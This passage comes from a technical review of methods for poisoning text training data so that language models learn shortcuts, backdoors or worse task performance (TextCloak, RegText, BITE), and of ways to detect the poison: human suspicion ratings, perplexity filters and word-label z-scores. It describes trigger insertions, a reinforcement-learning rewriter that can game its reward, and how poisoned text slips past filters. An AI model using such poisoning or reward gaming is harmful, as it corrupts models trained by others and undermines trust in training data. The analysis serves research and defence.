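Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters, $x_i\circ\eta_i$ is the *i*-th text with one word replaced, $y_i$ is its label, and *ℓ* is the loss. The most effective replacements were very repetitive. Five words made up 87% of the replacements in positive film reviews, and another five made up 60% in negative ones. The network could predict the label from these words alone. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the search and put "!" at the end of positive reviews and "@" at the end of negative ones, which worked as well. When they trained BERT on text with such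 hints, its parameters stopped updating after about 250 steps.

The word replacements were much less faithful than the punctuation marks. The search accepted any word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original, so "charming" could become "award-winning". In one review, "humor and lightness" became "humor and commander-in-chief". With a threshold of 0.9, "charming" became "lovely", but the edits were less effective at making the text unlearnable. For news stories and reading passages, Li and colleagues applied no threshold, arguing that one word is unlikely to change the meaning of a longer text. That is true of most words, but replacing a word like "not" can change the meaning.

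RegText, the method in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, inserts words instead of replacing them. It looks for rare words that occur mostly under one label, and gives a word *w* and label *y* the score

$$\log_2\frac{p(w,y)^3}{p(w)\,p(y)}-2\log_2(1+F_w)$$

where *p* is a probability estimated from the dataset and $F_w$ is the number of times the word occurs. The first term favours words tied to the label, and the second penalises common ones. In a sports story about motor racing, the program inserted "piston" twice, once producing "a stinging attack piston on Silverstone". Models fine-tuned on news stories edited this way classified their training examples perfectly but did worse on clean ones. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was right 38% of the time, against 91% after clean training.

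The published version of the RegText study also checked meaning with an entailment model, and between 94% and 98% of the edited texts passed. But the check ran in only one direction and counted "neutral" as a pass. An entailment model outputs "neutral" when one text neither implies nor contradicts the other, so a sentence about the weather could pass as a faithful version of the racing story. The average similarity, measured with the same encoder that TextCloak uses, was between 0.886 and 0.918.

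Zhang and Sun (2026) targeted large language models six months before TextCloak, which Zhao and colleagues believe was the first method to do so. Their method, described in *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms*, puts a sentence in front of each question to trigger the model's safety training. One question, about what happens if you rub an old lamp, began with "Here we list ways to create an acid rain locally." A Llama model fine-tuned on such questions answered 4.0% of one test set correctly, compared with 39.7% after clean training. Zhang and Sun report no similarity score, but the sentence about acid rain clearly adds new content to the question. *ExpShield*, another recent method, by Liu, Tran and colleagues (2026), uses invisible edits to stop models from memorising web text rather than to lower their performance on a task.

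### How the rewriter learns

Zhao and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the rewriter and Qwen3-8B as the surrogate. They asked the rewriter to add "subtle, instance-specific reasoning cues, procedural hints, or framing shifts" that a model might learn as shortcuts, and to leave the answers and any multiple-choice options unchanged.

Reinforcement learning then improves the rewriter by trial and error. For each batch of clean questions, the rewriter writes four alternative batches. The training program trains a fresh copy of the surrogate for one step on each alternative, then measures its loss on other clean questions, usually eight. The measured damage *D* is this loss minus the loss after one step on the clean batch.

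Two further scores check the quality of the text. If $x_i$ is a clean question, $\tilde{x}_i$ its rewritten version, $y_i$ the unchanged answer, and *b* the number of questions in the batch, they are

$$S_{\text{sem}}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\big(e(x_i\Vert y_i),\,e(\tilde{x}_i\Vert y_i)\big)$$

$$S_{\text{nat}}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\min\left\{1,\,\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(x_i\Vert y_i)}{\mathrm{PPL}(\tilde{x}_i\Vert y_i)}\right\}$$

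The symbol ∥ means that the program joins the question and answer into one text. The function *e* gives that text's embedding from a small SBERT encoder, and GPT-2 supplies the perplexity. The reward is

$$r=D+\min(S_{\text{sem}}-0.9,\,0)+\min(S_{\text{nat}}-0.9,\,0)$$

so each score costs nothing at 0.9 or above and lowers the reward below that. Training then makes the rewriter more likely to produce the alternatives that beat the average of their group of four, and less likely to produce the others.

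The formula lets the rewriter trade fidelity for damage, although Zhao and colleagues describe the thresholds as constraints. Suppose one alternative has damage 0.30 and similarity 0.95, another has damage 0.38 and similarity 0.84, and both read naturally. The first earns 0.30 and the second earns 0.38 − 0.06 = 0.32, so training favours the second even though it fails the similarity threshold.

The scores are also averages over a batch. If seven rewritten questions have a similarity of 0.95 and an eighth has 0.55, the average is 0.90, so there is no penalty, even though the eighth may have become a different question. Averaging also makes corpus-wide BERTScores hard to trust, but here it affects what the rewriter learns as well as the reported results.

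### Results on six datasets

Zhao and colleagues rewrote up to 1,200 training questions from each of six public datasets, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the rewritten questions, and tested the model on clean ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Clean training | Five random tokens appended | RegText | TextCloak | TextCloak's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
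| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 91.9 | 91.2 | 91.3 | 37.7 | 54.2 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 67.3 | 62.8 | 64.6 | 41.2 | 26.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 49.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 39.9 | 9.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.2 | 74.0 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 7.3 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 89.3 | 87.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 | 5.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 38.5 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 34.5 | 4.0 |
| Average | 69.4 | 66.7 | 67.6 | 51.7 | 17.7 |

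Two of the six datasets, ARC-Challenge and MedQA, account for three quarters of the average drop of 17.7 points. The average drop on the other four is 6.5 points. The results on ARC-Challenge and MedQA are still strong. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, but no other method lowered it by even two points.

TextCloak has no clear advantage on MATH or HumanEval. Its MATH score is 0.8 points below RegText's, and both vary by more than a point between runs. The HumanEval test has only 32 problems, so three runs make 96 attempts. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 70 of them after training on TextCloak's text and 71 after training on questions with random tokens at the end.

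Every token-level method lowered the average by less than 3 points, and the most damaging was random tokens, a control. Zhao and colleagues had to adapt the other methods to questions without fixed labels, so these methods' poor results are little evidence of how well they work on classifiers. The comparison also leaves out Zhang and Sun's method, which would have been harder to beat.

### Other models and diluted text

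Zhao and colleagues tested whether TextCloak transfers to models other than Qwen3-8B, using 24 combinations of dataset and model. TextCloak lowered accuracy relative to clean training in all 24, by about 16 points on average. It lowered accuracy more than any other method in 19 combinations and tied for the largest drop in another.

In three of the four exceptions, random tokens at the end of the question did more damage than TextCloak. They lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 23.0 points, compared with 14.5 for TextCloak, and Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 43.3 points, compared with 39.1. In other cases, accuracy rose by similar amounts after training on perturbed text. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 26.3% on MMLU-Pro after clean training but 46.6% after training on text with Li and colleagues' word replacements. Changes this large suggest that some of the fine-tuning was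 unstable regardless of what the text contained. The HumanEval scores for these models all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 32, so they probably come from single runs.

TextCloak also worked with several fine-tuning methods. It was least effective when the trainer updated all of the model's parameters, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model having more capacity to adapt to the edited text. They also tried to remove the effect by paraphrasing the text, stripping its punctuation and converting it to lowercase, but most of the damage remained. The most successful countermeasure was adversarial training, which prepares a model for perturbed inputs.

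Diluting the protected text with clean text hardly helped the trainer. In sets of 1,000 questions of which only 20% came from TextCloak, the model's accuracy was as follows:

| Test | Clean text only | 20% protected, rest from a similar dataset | 20% protected, rest from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 91–92 | 40.8 | 49.2 |
| MedQA | 63–64 | 32.0 | 31.3 |

UPTON's class-wide edits had lost much of their effect by the time clean posts made up three quarters of the data. In the TextCloak study, 200 rewritten questions, all with correct answers, had more effect than the 800 clean ones mixed with them. Accuracy on MedQA was even lower than the 41.2% in the main experiment, where every question was protected, and not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

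Zhao and colleagues conclude that clean text can't override the patterns TextCloak creates, but they don't show what the models got wrong. A model would score badly if it picked the wrong option or if it stopped giving its answer in the expected form, and the second problem might be much easier to repair. A few dozen of the wrong answers would be enough to show which problem the models had.

### What happens without each reward

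Zhao and colleagues retrained the rewriter without some of the reward terms. The accuracies in this table are again for Qwen3-8B, and the last two columns are averages over the three datasets.

| Terms in the reward | ARC-Challenge | MATH | MedQA | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, similarity, perplexity | 42.7 | 34.5 | 41.2 | 0.96 | 12.4 |
| Similarity, perplexity | 74.4 | 35.3 | 47.0 | 0.96 | 13.5 |
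| Damage, perplexity | 73.0 | 39.0 | 50.2 | 0.48 | 7.1 |
| Damage, similarity | 61.4 | 35.7 | 47.3 | 0.95 | 11.5 |
| Damage only | 89.6 | 37.6 | 63.6 | 0.12 | 20.0 |
| None (untrained rewriter) | 81.8 | 36.3 | 64.7 | 0.91 | 9.6 |

The rewriter did less damage when it no longer had to keep the meaning, although one would expect it to do more. Without the similarity penalty, similarity fell to 0.48 and the damage shrank on all three datasets, disappearing on MATH. With damage as the only reward, similarity fell to 0.12 and Qwen3-8B did almost as well on ARC-Challenge as after clean training.

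Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalties stop the rewriter from gaming its reward. The reward is a noisy estimate of damage, based on one training step and eight test questions, so an unconstrained rewriter can probably find text that scores well without harming a fully trained model. It may also matter that a text with a similarity of 0.12 is no longer a science question. A model trained on it may learn something odd about that kind of text and still answer real science questions normally. Under either explanation, the damage depends on the rewritten questions staying close to the originals, so a high similarity score doesn't show that the text is safe to train on.

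The table also only partly supports the claim that measured damage is the key training signal. The claim is plausible for ARC-Challenge, where removing the damage term raised accuracy from 42.7% to 74.4%. But on MedQA, a rewriter trained only to keep its similarity and perplexity scores above 0.9 still lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 47.0%, about three quarters of the full effect, and the study doesn't explain why.

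### Why random tokens score 0.97

By similarity alone, an owner would choose five random tokens over TextCloak.

| Edit | Similarity | Perplexity | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean text) | 1.00 | 17.8 | – |
| Five random tokens at the end | 0.97 | 28.0 | 2.7 |
| Li and colleagues' word replacements | 0.97 | 21.9 | 1.9 |
| TextCloak | 0.95 | 11.4 | 17.7 |
| RegText | 0.94 | 20.2 | 1.8 |
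| Five random tokens at the start | 0.91 | 28.1 | 1.7 |

All five edits pass the threshold of 0.9, including the two that add gibberish. Only the perplexity reveals a problem with the random tokens. The ratio of 17.8 to 28.0 is about 0.64, well below the 0.9 required by TextCloak's reward.

The random tokens lower the similarity less at the end of the text because sentence encoders give more weight to the beginning. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted meaningless placeholder text into documents and compared the embeddings before and after. For encoders that mark word positions the way BERT does, inserting 20% of the document's length gave an average similarity of 0.885 when the insertion was at the start and 0.963 when it was at the end. These figures are close to the 0.91 and 0.97 for TextCloak's random tokens. The bias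 remained when they shuffled the sentences, so writers' habit of putting important points first can't fully explain it. They suspect it comes from training, where developers cut off the ends of long texts, so the encoder is trained on more beginnings than endings. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found the same tendency in newer encoders. For an OpenAI encoder, the embedding of a full text had a similarity of 0.87 to that of its first segment and 0.73 to that of its last.

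An editor can therefore get a higher score by putting any additions late in the text. A rewriter trained with rewards from such an encoder could learn to do this without anyone planning it.

### The unchanged answer raises the score

TextCloak's similarity score compares the question and answer together, although the rewriter changes only the question. Identical text on both sides pulls the two embeddings closer. As a rough model, suppose that the embedding of the joined text points in the direction of *q* + *a*, where *q* and *a* are the embeddings of the question and answer. (Lee and colleagues found that a weighted sum of sentence embeddings accounts for about 88% of the variation in a document's embedding.) If all the embeddings have length 1, and the answer is at right angles to both versions of the question, then

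$$\cos(q+a,\;\tilde{q}+a)=\frac{\cos(q,\tilde{q})+1}{2}$$

A rewritten question with a similarity of 0.80 to the original therefore reaches 0.90 once the program attaches the answer, which is just enough to avoid the penalty.

The size of this effect depends on how much of the text stays the same. The answer to a MATH problem is often a single number, so keeping it unchanged should make little difference. In ARC-Challenge, the rewriter also keeps the four answer options, which can be longer than the question. In HumanEval, the unchanged answer is a complete program. Zhao and colleagues report only an average over the six datasets and don't give the similarity of the questions alone, which would have better tested whether the rewriter kept their meaning.

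Long passages are also a problem because the encoder cuts off input after 256 word pieces by default, according to documentation quoted by luciancap001 in the Hugging Face thread *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*. A RACE example starts with a long reading passage, followed by the question and the options. If the passage reaches that limit, the question does not affect the score.

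### Why low perplexity costs nothing

Because $S_{\text{nat}}$ is capped, a rewritten text loses reward if it is much less predictable than the original, but not if it is much more predictable. TextCloak's average perplexity is 11.4, more than a third below the clean text's 17.8, and this difference still receives the full naturalness score.

Most of the difference probably comes from using a language model as the writer, since the untrained rewriter's text had an even lower perplexity, 9.6. The perplexity penalty seems to have had little effect on perplexity, which changed from 12.4 to 11.5 when the penalty was removed. A filter could still look for a consistent shift of this kind from the clean text.

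Unusually low perplexity can also point to a more serious fault, a rewritten question that hints at its answer. The program computes perplexity over the question and answer together, so a hint lowers the figure by making the answer easier to predict. Such leaks would make the poisoning more effective, because a model that learns to find the answer in the question will do badly on clean questions that don't contain it. The rewriter's instructions forbid leaks, but the reward doesn't penalise them. Zhao and colleagues could have tested for them by checking whether a model answers the rewritten questions correctly more often than the clean ones.

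### Ratings by people and models

Three people and three language models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) rated 20 examples from each dataset on a scale from 1 to 3. Each rater saw the clean question, the edited question and the answer, without knowing which method had made the edit. MEM-5 in this table inserts five trigger tokens. Its developers designed it for models that match images with text.

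| Text | No sign of tampering | Fluency | Usefulness to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.92 | 2.93 | 2.99 |
| TextCloak | 2.82 | 2.94 | 2.91 |
| Li and colleagues' word replacements | 2.25 | 2.03 | 1.65 |
| MEM-5 | 1.35 | 1.57 | 1.94 |

These ratings are better evidence than the similarity score. Li and colleagues' replacements scored higher on similarity than TextCloak's text, 0.97 against 0.95, but the raters found them far less useful. TextCloak's average rating of 2.91 also means that most of its questions remained clearly answerable. If no rater gave a 1, about 9% of the ratings were a 2, the rating for questions with some ambiguity or loss of clarity.

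The study averages the scores from people and models together, so it doesn't show whether they agreed. It also doesn't give separate scores for each dataset. Those for the ARC-Challenge questions would be especially useful, given how much damage the questions caused.

None of the three scales measures whether the clean and edited questions mean the same thing. The usefulness scale measures whether a person can answer the question with confidence, with lower scores if information is missing, misleading or changed. A question with an extra hint is easier to answer, so it would probably get the top score.

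### The added hint

Zhao and colleagues print only one rewritten question, and it contains such a hint. The rewriter inserted the words "After locating the other endpoint" into a geometry problem from MATH. The similarity is 0.988. They call the text semantically faithful and describe the insertion as a shortcut that stops the model from learning to solve problems in general.

The edited problem passes the two-way test if one compares only the questions, because the hint doesn't change the answer. The full text fails in one direction, though, since anyone who reads it can recover the clean problem, while a reader of the clean problem has to work out the first step alone. The sentence about the clinic failed in the same way when an editor added the year it opened. The hint is arguably shared knowledge among mathematicians, who would start by finding the endpoint anyway, but less so among the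 students for whom people write such problems.

This failure follows from the instructions, which require the rewriter to preserve the meaning exactly but also allow it to add brief reasoning or procedural framing as long as the correct answer stays the same. In practice, the study therefore requires only that the answer be preserved.

The example is also an odd choice because it comes from MATH, the dataset on which TextCloak did the least damage. It doesn't show what kind of rewriting lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 54 points. That rewriting could be the same sort of harmless-looking hint, or something a teacher would notice at once.

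A teacher who publishes course materials may not want even the hint in the geometry problem. An exercise tests whether students can find the first step, and the edited version tells them what it is.

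## Whether readers and filters notice the edits

An edit can look like tampering even if it keeps the text's meaning, as the token "cf" does in the middle of a review. Edits that change the meaning can be harder to notice. If "March" becomes "April" in "The clinic did not raise its fees in March", the sentence is wrong, but only someone who knows the clinic or has the clean text could tell. People who check training data rarely have the clean text, so they are much more likely to catch a stray token than a wrong month.

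To find out what people notice, researchers usually mix edited texts with untouched ones and ask which look altered. (The raters in the TextCloak study, by contrast, had the clean question beside the edited one.)

### Four scores for the same attack

*BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) presents a clean-label attack that uses many ordinary words, such as "perhaps", as triggers. The paper compares it with two older attacks that rewrite whole sentences, one in the style of the Bible and one to fit a rare sentence structure, and scores each attack for both faithfulness and suspicion.

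For each attack, five crowdworkers sorted a mix of 50 poisoned and 150 clean film reviews into human-written and machine-edited, and a vote decided each case. The suspicion score is the macro F1, which averages how well the vote identified the edited texts and how well it identified the clean ones. Three other workers rated how similar 30 edited texts were to their clean versions, from 1 for unrelated to 3 for the same meaning. People also labelled 60 edited texts to check whether the original label still fitted. The naturalness score is the share of texts that a classifier accepted as grammatical.

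| Attack | Naturalness (higher is better) | Suspicion (lower is harder to spot) | Similarity, 1 to 3 | Label still fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible style | 0.79 | 0.57 | 2.11 | 0.80 |
| Rare sentence structure | 0.39 | 0.71 | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| BITE | 0.60 | 0.61 | 2.21 | 0.78 |

A suspicion score of 0.61 is not far above the roughly 0.50 expected from sorting the texts at random into piles of 50 and 150. The study doesn't give the actual counts, but the workers would score 0.61 if their votes flagged 50 texts, 21 of them correctly. They could therefore spot some of BITE's edits but probably missed many.

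BITE had the best similarity rating, but the Bible-style texts were slightly harder to spot. With 50 poisoned texts per attack, that difference is too small to mean much. The similarity ratings are more informative, because none of the attacks scored far above 2, which stood for "somewhat related". For example, BITE turned "A trashy, exploitative, thoroughly unpleasant experience" into "A very trashy, exploitative, and deeply emotionally charged film". The new sentence reads well enough but omits that the film was unpleasant, even though the program was supposed to reject any word change that took the sentence-embedding similarity below 0.9.

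The suspicion score comes from poisoned training reviews, which workers checked for tampering, while the other three scores, for similarity and labels, come from reviews that the attacker edited later to trigger the backdoor. Those later edits put words associated with praise into negative reviews, so they may distort the meaning more than the training edits did.

### Grading suspicion from 1 to 5

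Asking people to sort texts into two groups doesn't show how sure they are. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) instead used a five-point scale, where 1 means "very confident" that a person wrote the text with no computer alteration, 3 means uncertain, and 5 means very confident that a computer altered it. Crowdworkers made 3,715 judgements on sentences from film reviews and on versions that four attack programs had edited. None of the programs poisons training data, but they include TextFooler, which UPTON uses, and GeneticAttack.

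| Sentences | Average suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% |
| GeneticAttack (synonyms) | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 2.24 | 21% |
| Pruthi (misspellings) | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE (words suggested by BERT) | 2.68 | 35% |

Readers rated even the worst program's sentences on the "human" side of "uncertain". The small differences in ratings between the two synonym programs' sentences and the originals could be due to chance, although TextFooler changed one review's opening from "graced with the kind of social texture and realism" to "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike". Readers also suspected about one in six unedited sentences, so a reviewer who discards whatever looks odd will lose a fair amount of good text.

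Of the 315 sentences that three people rated, only 43 got the same rating from all three. When Tonni and colleagues told another group that most of the sentences were altered, average suspicion rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the programs ranked in the same order. A suspicion score is therefore more useful for comparing methods within a study than as an absolute figure.

The detection rate depends just as much on which ratings count as suspicious. If only 4 and 5 count, people recognised 27% of the altered sentences. If everything above 1 counts, they recognised 71%, which Tonni and colleagues note is closer to the 60% in an earlier survey by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023). But under the looser rule people also flagged 61% of the original sentences, compared with 21% in that survey, so the agreement means little. Detection rates should always be reported with the rate for clean text.

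Suspicion was almost unrelated to similarity. Its correlation with the BERTScore F1 was −0.094, so the score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in suspicion. Ten other measures did little better, with BLEURT the strongest at −0.138. The test was hard because most sentences had a single rating and the four programs' average BERTScores all lay between 0.984 and 0.986. But light edits usually score within such a narrow range, and there BERTScore didn't separate the program rated most suspicious from the one rated least.

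### When the most similar text is the easiest to spot

The most obvious tampering can score higher on similarity than subtler edits. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025), seven students looked for poisoned film reviews on pages that mixed ten poisoned texts with ten clean ones. After practising, they judged 20 texts from each of ten attacks. This table compares their results for four of the attacks with two automatic scores, including ParaScore, which was designed for paraphrases.

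| Change to the text | ParaScore | Sentence-embedding similarity | Meaning kept, rated 1 to 5 | Poisoned texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted "I watch this 3D movie" | 0.939 | 0.818 | 3.27 | 22% |
| Rare sentence structure | 0.911 | 0.690 | 2.10 | 38% |
| Bible style | 0.883 | 0.577 | 3.69 | 36% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.913 | 0.647 | 3.91 | 94% |

The inserted sentence scored highest on both automatic measures because the rest of the review was unchanged. The students missed only 22% of these texts, but they missed 94% of the plain paraphrases and thought the paraphrases kept the meaning better. The random tokens in the TextCloak study also got a high similarity score because the rest of the text was unchanged, and You and Lowd's results show that people notice this sort of edit.

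Perplexity was no better a guide. Inserting the sentence lowered the average perplexity by 123, which would normally suggest more natural text. A few very short reviews with enormous perplexities may account for most of this drop, since adding a string of common words makes such texts more predictable. Medians are therefore safer for comparing perplexities.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter removes texts whose perplexity is above a threshold. *BhashaGuard* (2026), which covers poisoned Hindi text, sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean text. This threshold removes about 5% of clean text, along with any poisoned text above it.

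Clean text often has high perplexity too. Gupta and Krishna inserted the meaningless token "cf" into some of the reviews in a training set, then ranked them all by perplexity. Only 3 of the 100 highest-ranked sentences were poisoned. Finding 80% of the poisoned sentences would have required reading about 20,000 sentences, roughly a third of the set. They also tested ONION, a filter that deletes individual words if they raise a sentence's perplexity. It reduced the trigger's success in their own clean-label attack from 100% to 31%, but the classifier's accuracy on clean reviews fell from 95.3% to 57.9%, not far above guessing. ONION's developers had reported much better results, partly because they used triggers of several tokens, which stop working if any one token is deleted.

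These filters all flag high perplexity, but poisoned text written by a language model tends to have low perplexity. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, found this when they compared reviews rewritten by ChatGPT with reviews containing inserted rare tokens. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports the same for biased answers hidden in fine-tuning data. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, found it in training data that raises a model's benchmark score while planting a backdoor. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found it when they compared ordinary web pages with the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to web crawlers.

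| Poisoned text | Study | Clean perplexity | Poisoned perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with rare tokens inserted | Li and colleagues | 234.9 | 485.7 |
| Film reviews rewritten by ChatGPT | Li and colleagues | 234.9 | 76.6 |
| Biased answers | *Cascading Adversarial Bias* | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| Exam questions | Wu and colleagues | 24.7 | 20.7 |
| Tweets | Wu and colleagues | 233.1 | 59.0 |
| Sensitive but harmless requests | Wu and colleagues | 92.4 | 34.8 |
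| Poison Fountain text | *Anti-AI in the Wild* | 42 | 31 |

The two figures in each row can be compared only with each other, because the texts and some of the scoring models differ between rows. The poisoned text is more predictable than the clean text in six of the seven rows.

Wu and colleagues tested a filter that flags only high-perplexity text. With false alarms limited to 5% of clean texts, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned exam questions and none of the poisoned tweets or requests. The AUCs were 0.414, 0.098 and 0.084 respectively. An AUC far below 0.5 means that perplexity separates the two groups well, but the poisoned texts tend to have the lower scores. Reversing the ranking would give AUCs of 0.586, 0.902 and 0.916, and Wu and colleagues suggest that flagging low-perplexity text instead may help.

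They didn't test such a filter, though, and these poisoned examples were mislabelled rather than edited in a way that preserved their meaning. In the tweets and requests, the trigger was also the subject of the text, such as AI, so some of the difference in perplexity may come from the subject rather than the tampering.

A two-sided filter is easy to build. If $q_a$ is the perplexity below which a share *a* of clean texts fall, the filter flags a text *z* when

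$$\mathrm{PPL}(z)<q_{0.025}\quad\text{or}\quad\mathrm{PPL}(z)>q_{0.975}$$

A two-sided filter that flags 5% of clean text splits its false alarms between high and low perplexity, so it catches slightly fewer clumsy edits than a one-sided filter with the same false alarm rate. Low perplexity is also weak evidence of tampering, because legal boilerplate, famous quotations and a great deal of honest text written with a language model are very predictable. Comparing whole batches makes more sense. If one contributor's 500 texts have a median perplexity of 12 and everybody else's have a median of 18, that batch is worth a closer look even if no single text is unusual.

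Filtering out texts with unusually high or low perplexity doesn't help when the poisoned and clean texts have similar perplexities. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), where the poison is in the worked reasoning that models learn from, a threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned texts also removed 18% of the clean ones.

### Grammar, spelling and general quality

Grammar checkers can also miss poisoned text that has been rewritten fluently. Using an automatic checker, Li and colleagues found an average of 6.6 errors in a clean Yelp review, 22.0 after inserting rare tokens, and 1.2 after a ChatGPT rewrite. A filter that rejects text with too many errors would catch the inserted tokens but pass the rewrites more readily than the clean reviews. An unexplained drop in errors is therefore as useful a warning sign as a rise, at least in reviews and forum posts, where people write carelessly.

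Spelling checkers catch misspellings, which also make readers suspicious, but not word swaps like UPTON's.

The filters that prepare web pages for pretraining also select text by its form. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran Poison Fountain's output through public versions of four such filtering pipelines. In a sample of that output checked by hand, 68% contained false claims, misused software functions or broken logic. The code pipeline kept 93.6% of the faulty code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Two of the three text pipelines removed most of the faulty text, largely through a rule that most words must contain a letter. That rule removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation.

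Those texts are wrong from the start, so they show what the pipelines miss but not how they treat edits. A second test in the study compared three published sets of poisoned text and code with their clean versions. The shares of poisoned and clean versions that survived filtering never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases more of the poisoned versions survived. The three text pipelines did not distinguish film reviews containing a rare trigger word from their clean versions. A separate perplexity filter removed 3.4 percentage points more of the poisoned reviews than of the clean ones, but the public pipelines don't include such a filter.

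More elaborate filters have also done poorly on well-written poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary ones from a set of mathematics problems, then tried to find them with three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged quality. In most settings, the filters found none of the poison. The best setting had an F1 of 0.378 and missed more than half of it.

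Poisoned examples are so rare that even a better filter could flag mostly ordinary ones. A filter with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 252 of those 5,040 ordinary examples. If it also caught all 100 poisoned ones, only 28% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. If it caught only 2.8% of them, the detection rate Wu and colleagues measured on exam questions, about three of the 255 flagged examples would be poisoned.

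### Counting words across the corpus

Edits that look harmless one at a time can form an obvious pattern together. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and an editor changes "really" to "truly" in 40 positive reviews. "The acting is truly good" means the same as "The acting is really good", and no reader would find it odd. But the counts change a good deal. (For simplicity, no review contains both words.)

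| Word | Positive reviews, before | Negative reviews, before | Positive reviews, after | Negative reviews, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 60 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| truly | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

Gupta, Yan and Ren measure this kind of imbalance with a z-score. If a share $p_0$ of all texts have a certain label, and a word *w* appears in $f$ texts, of which a share $\hat p$ have that label, then

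$$z(w)=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/f}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the label's share among reviews containing the word and its share overall, and the denominator is the typical size of that difference by chance. Before the edits, both words have a score of 0. Afterwards, "truly" appears in 80 reviews, 75% of them positive, so its score is 0.25/0.056, or about 4.5. The score for "really" is −4.5, because the editor removed it only from positive reviews. A single swap would have raised the score for "truly" to only 0.16, and ten swaps would have raised it to 1.4. No individual review contains the evidence, so neither a reader nor a filter that scores texts one by one would find it.

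A high score does not prove poisoning. "Dull" should predict a negative review even in a clean corpus. By chance alone, about 13 of 5,000 words with no real connection to the label would be expected to score above 3 or below −3. A person therefore has to go through the list and judge whether each word has a good reason to predict the label.

Anyone who has the clean corpus can list the changes and skip most of the statistics. The list would show "really" becoming "truly" 40 times, always in a positive review. If the editor had ignored the labels, the chance of all 40 changes falling in positive reviews would be about one in a trillion. Such a list would also have exposed the repetitive replacements in *Make Text Unlearnable*.

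The counts from BITE are just as lopsided. In the clean film reviews, "perhaps" appeared in 4 positive and 7 negative texts. The program added it to 137 more positive ones, which gave it a z-score of 10.5. "Also" reached 10.5 too, but it was already in 67 positive and 27 negative clean reviews, so its score was around 4 before any edits. A reviewer who used a threshold of 3 and had no clean corpus for comparison would have suspected "also" whether or not the reviews had been edited.

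Finding the pattern is easier than undoing its effect. Gupta, Yan and Ren built a defence that deletes every word with a z-score above 3 from the training texts. These are the results on film reviews when 5% of the training texts were poisoned:

| Attack | Success without a defence | After ONION | After deleting high-scoring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible style | 31.5% | 35.8% | 27.9% |
| Rare sentence structure | 49.9% | 57.0% | 33.9% |
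| BITE | 66.2% | 60.3% | 56.7% |

Deleting the words made all three attacks less successful and lowered accuracy on clean reviews by at most one percentage point, while ONION lowered it by three to four points and made two of the attacks more successful. BITE still worked more than half the time after the deletions. Its program had ranked 6,390 words by their connection with the positive label, and the many weaker ones presumably stayed in the text. If the reviewer can identify the contributor responsible, discarding everything from that contributor would probably be more effective than deleting words.

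Li and colleagues also compared how often different sentence structures appeared in poisoned training sets and in a small clean sample, using a score that rises as the two diverge. On news stories, the clean training set scored 1.21, the attack that gave every edited sentence the same rare structure scored 1.34, and the ChatGPT rewrites scored 1.24. The score therefore distinguished the rare-structure attack from clean text but barely distinguished the rewrites.

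Word-label counts also need labels, which most fine-tuning data for language models lacks. A reviewer can still compare word frequencies between contributors, or between an edited corpus and its clean version, but this works only if the edits repeat the same words. Models trained on Gisler and colleagues' paraphrases picked up a preference for dolphins even though the paraphrases contained none of the obvious words.

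## Whether the trained model gives the edits away

Reading, filtering and counting words test only the text. The only direct way to find out whether edits change a model is to train one copy on the clean text and another on the perturbed text, then compare the two. This takes far more computing than calculating a BERTScore. It also requires the clean text, so an owner or publisher can do it more easily than a company that has only the edited version.

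### Training a pair of models

Both copies should start from the same parameters and train on the same number of examples, in the same order and with the same settings. Any difference between them then comes from the edits or from chance. Chance can matter a good deal, so the tester should train several copies of each kind. With *k* copies of each, and standard deviations of $s_c$ for the scores after clean training and $s_p$ after perturbed training, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

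$$\sqrt{\frac{s_c^2+s_p^2}{k}}$$

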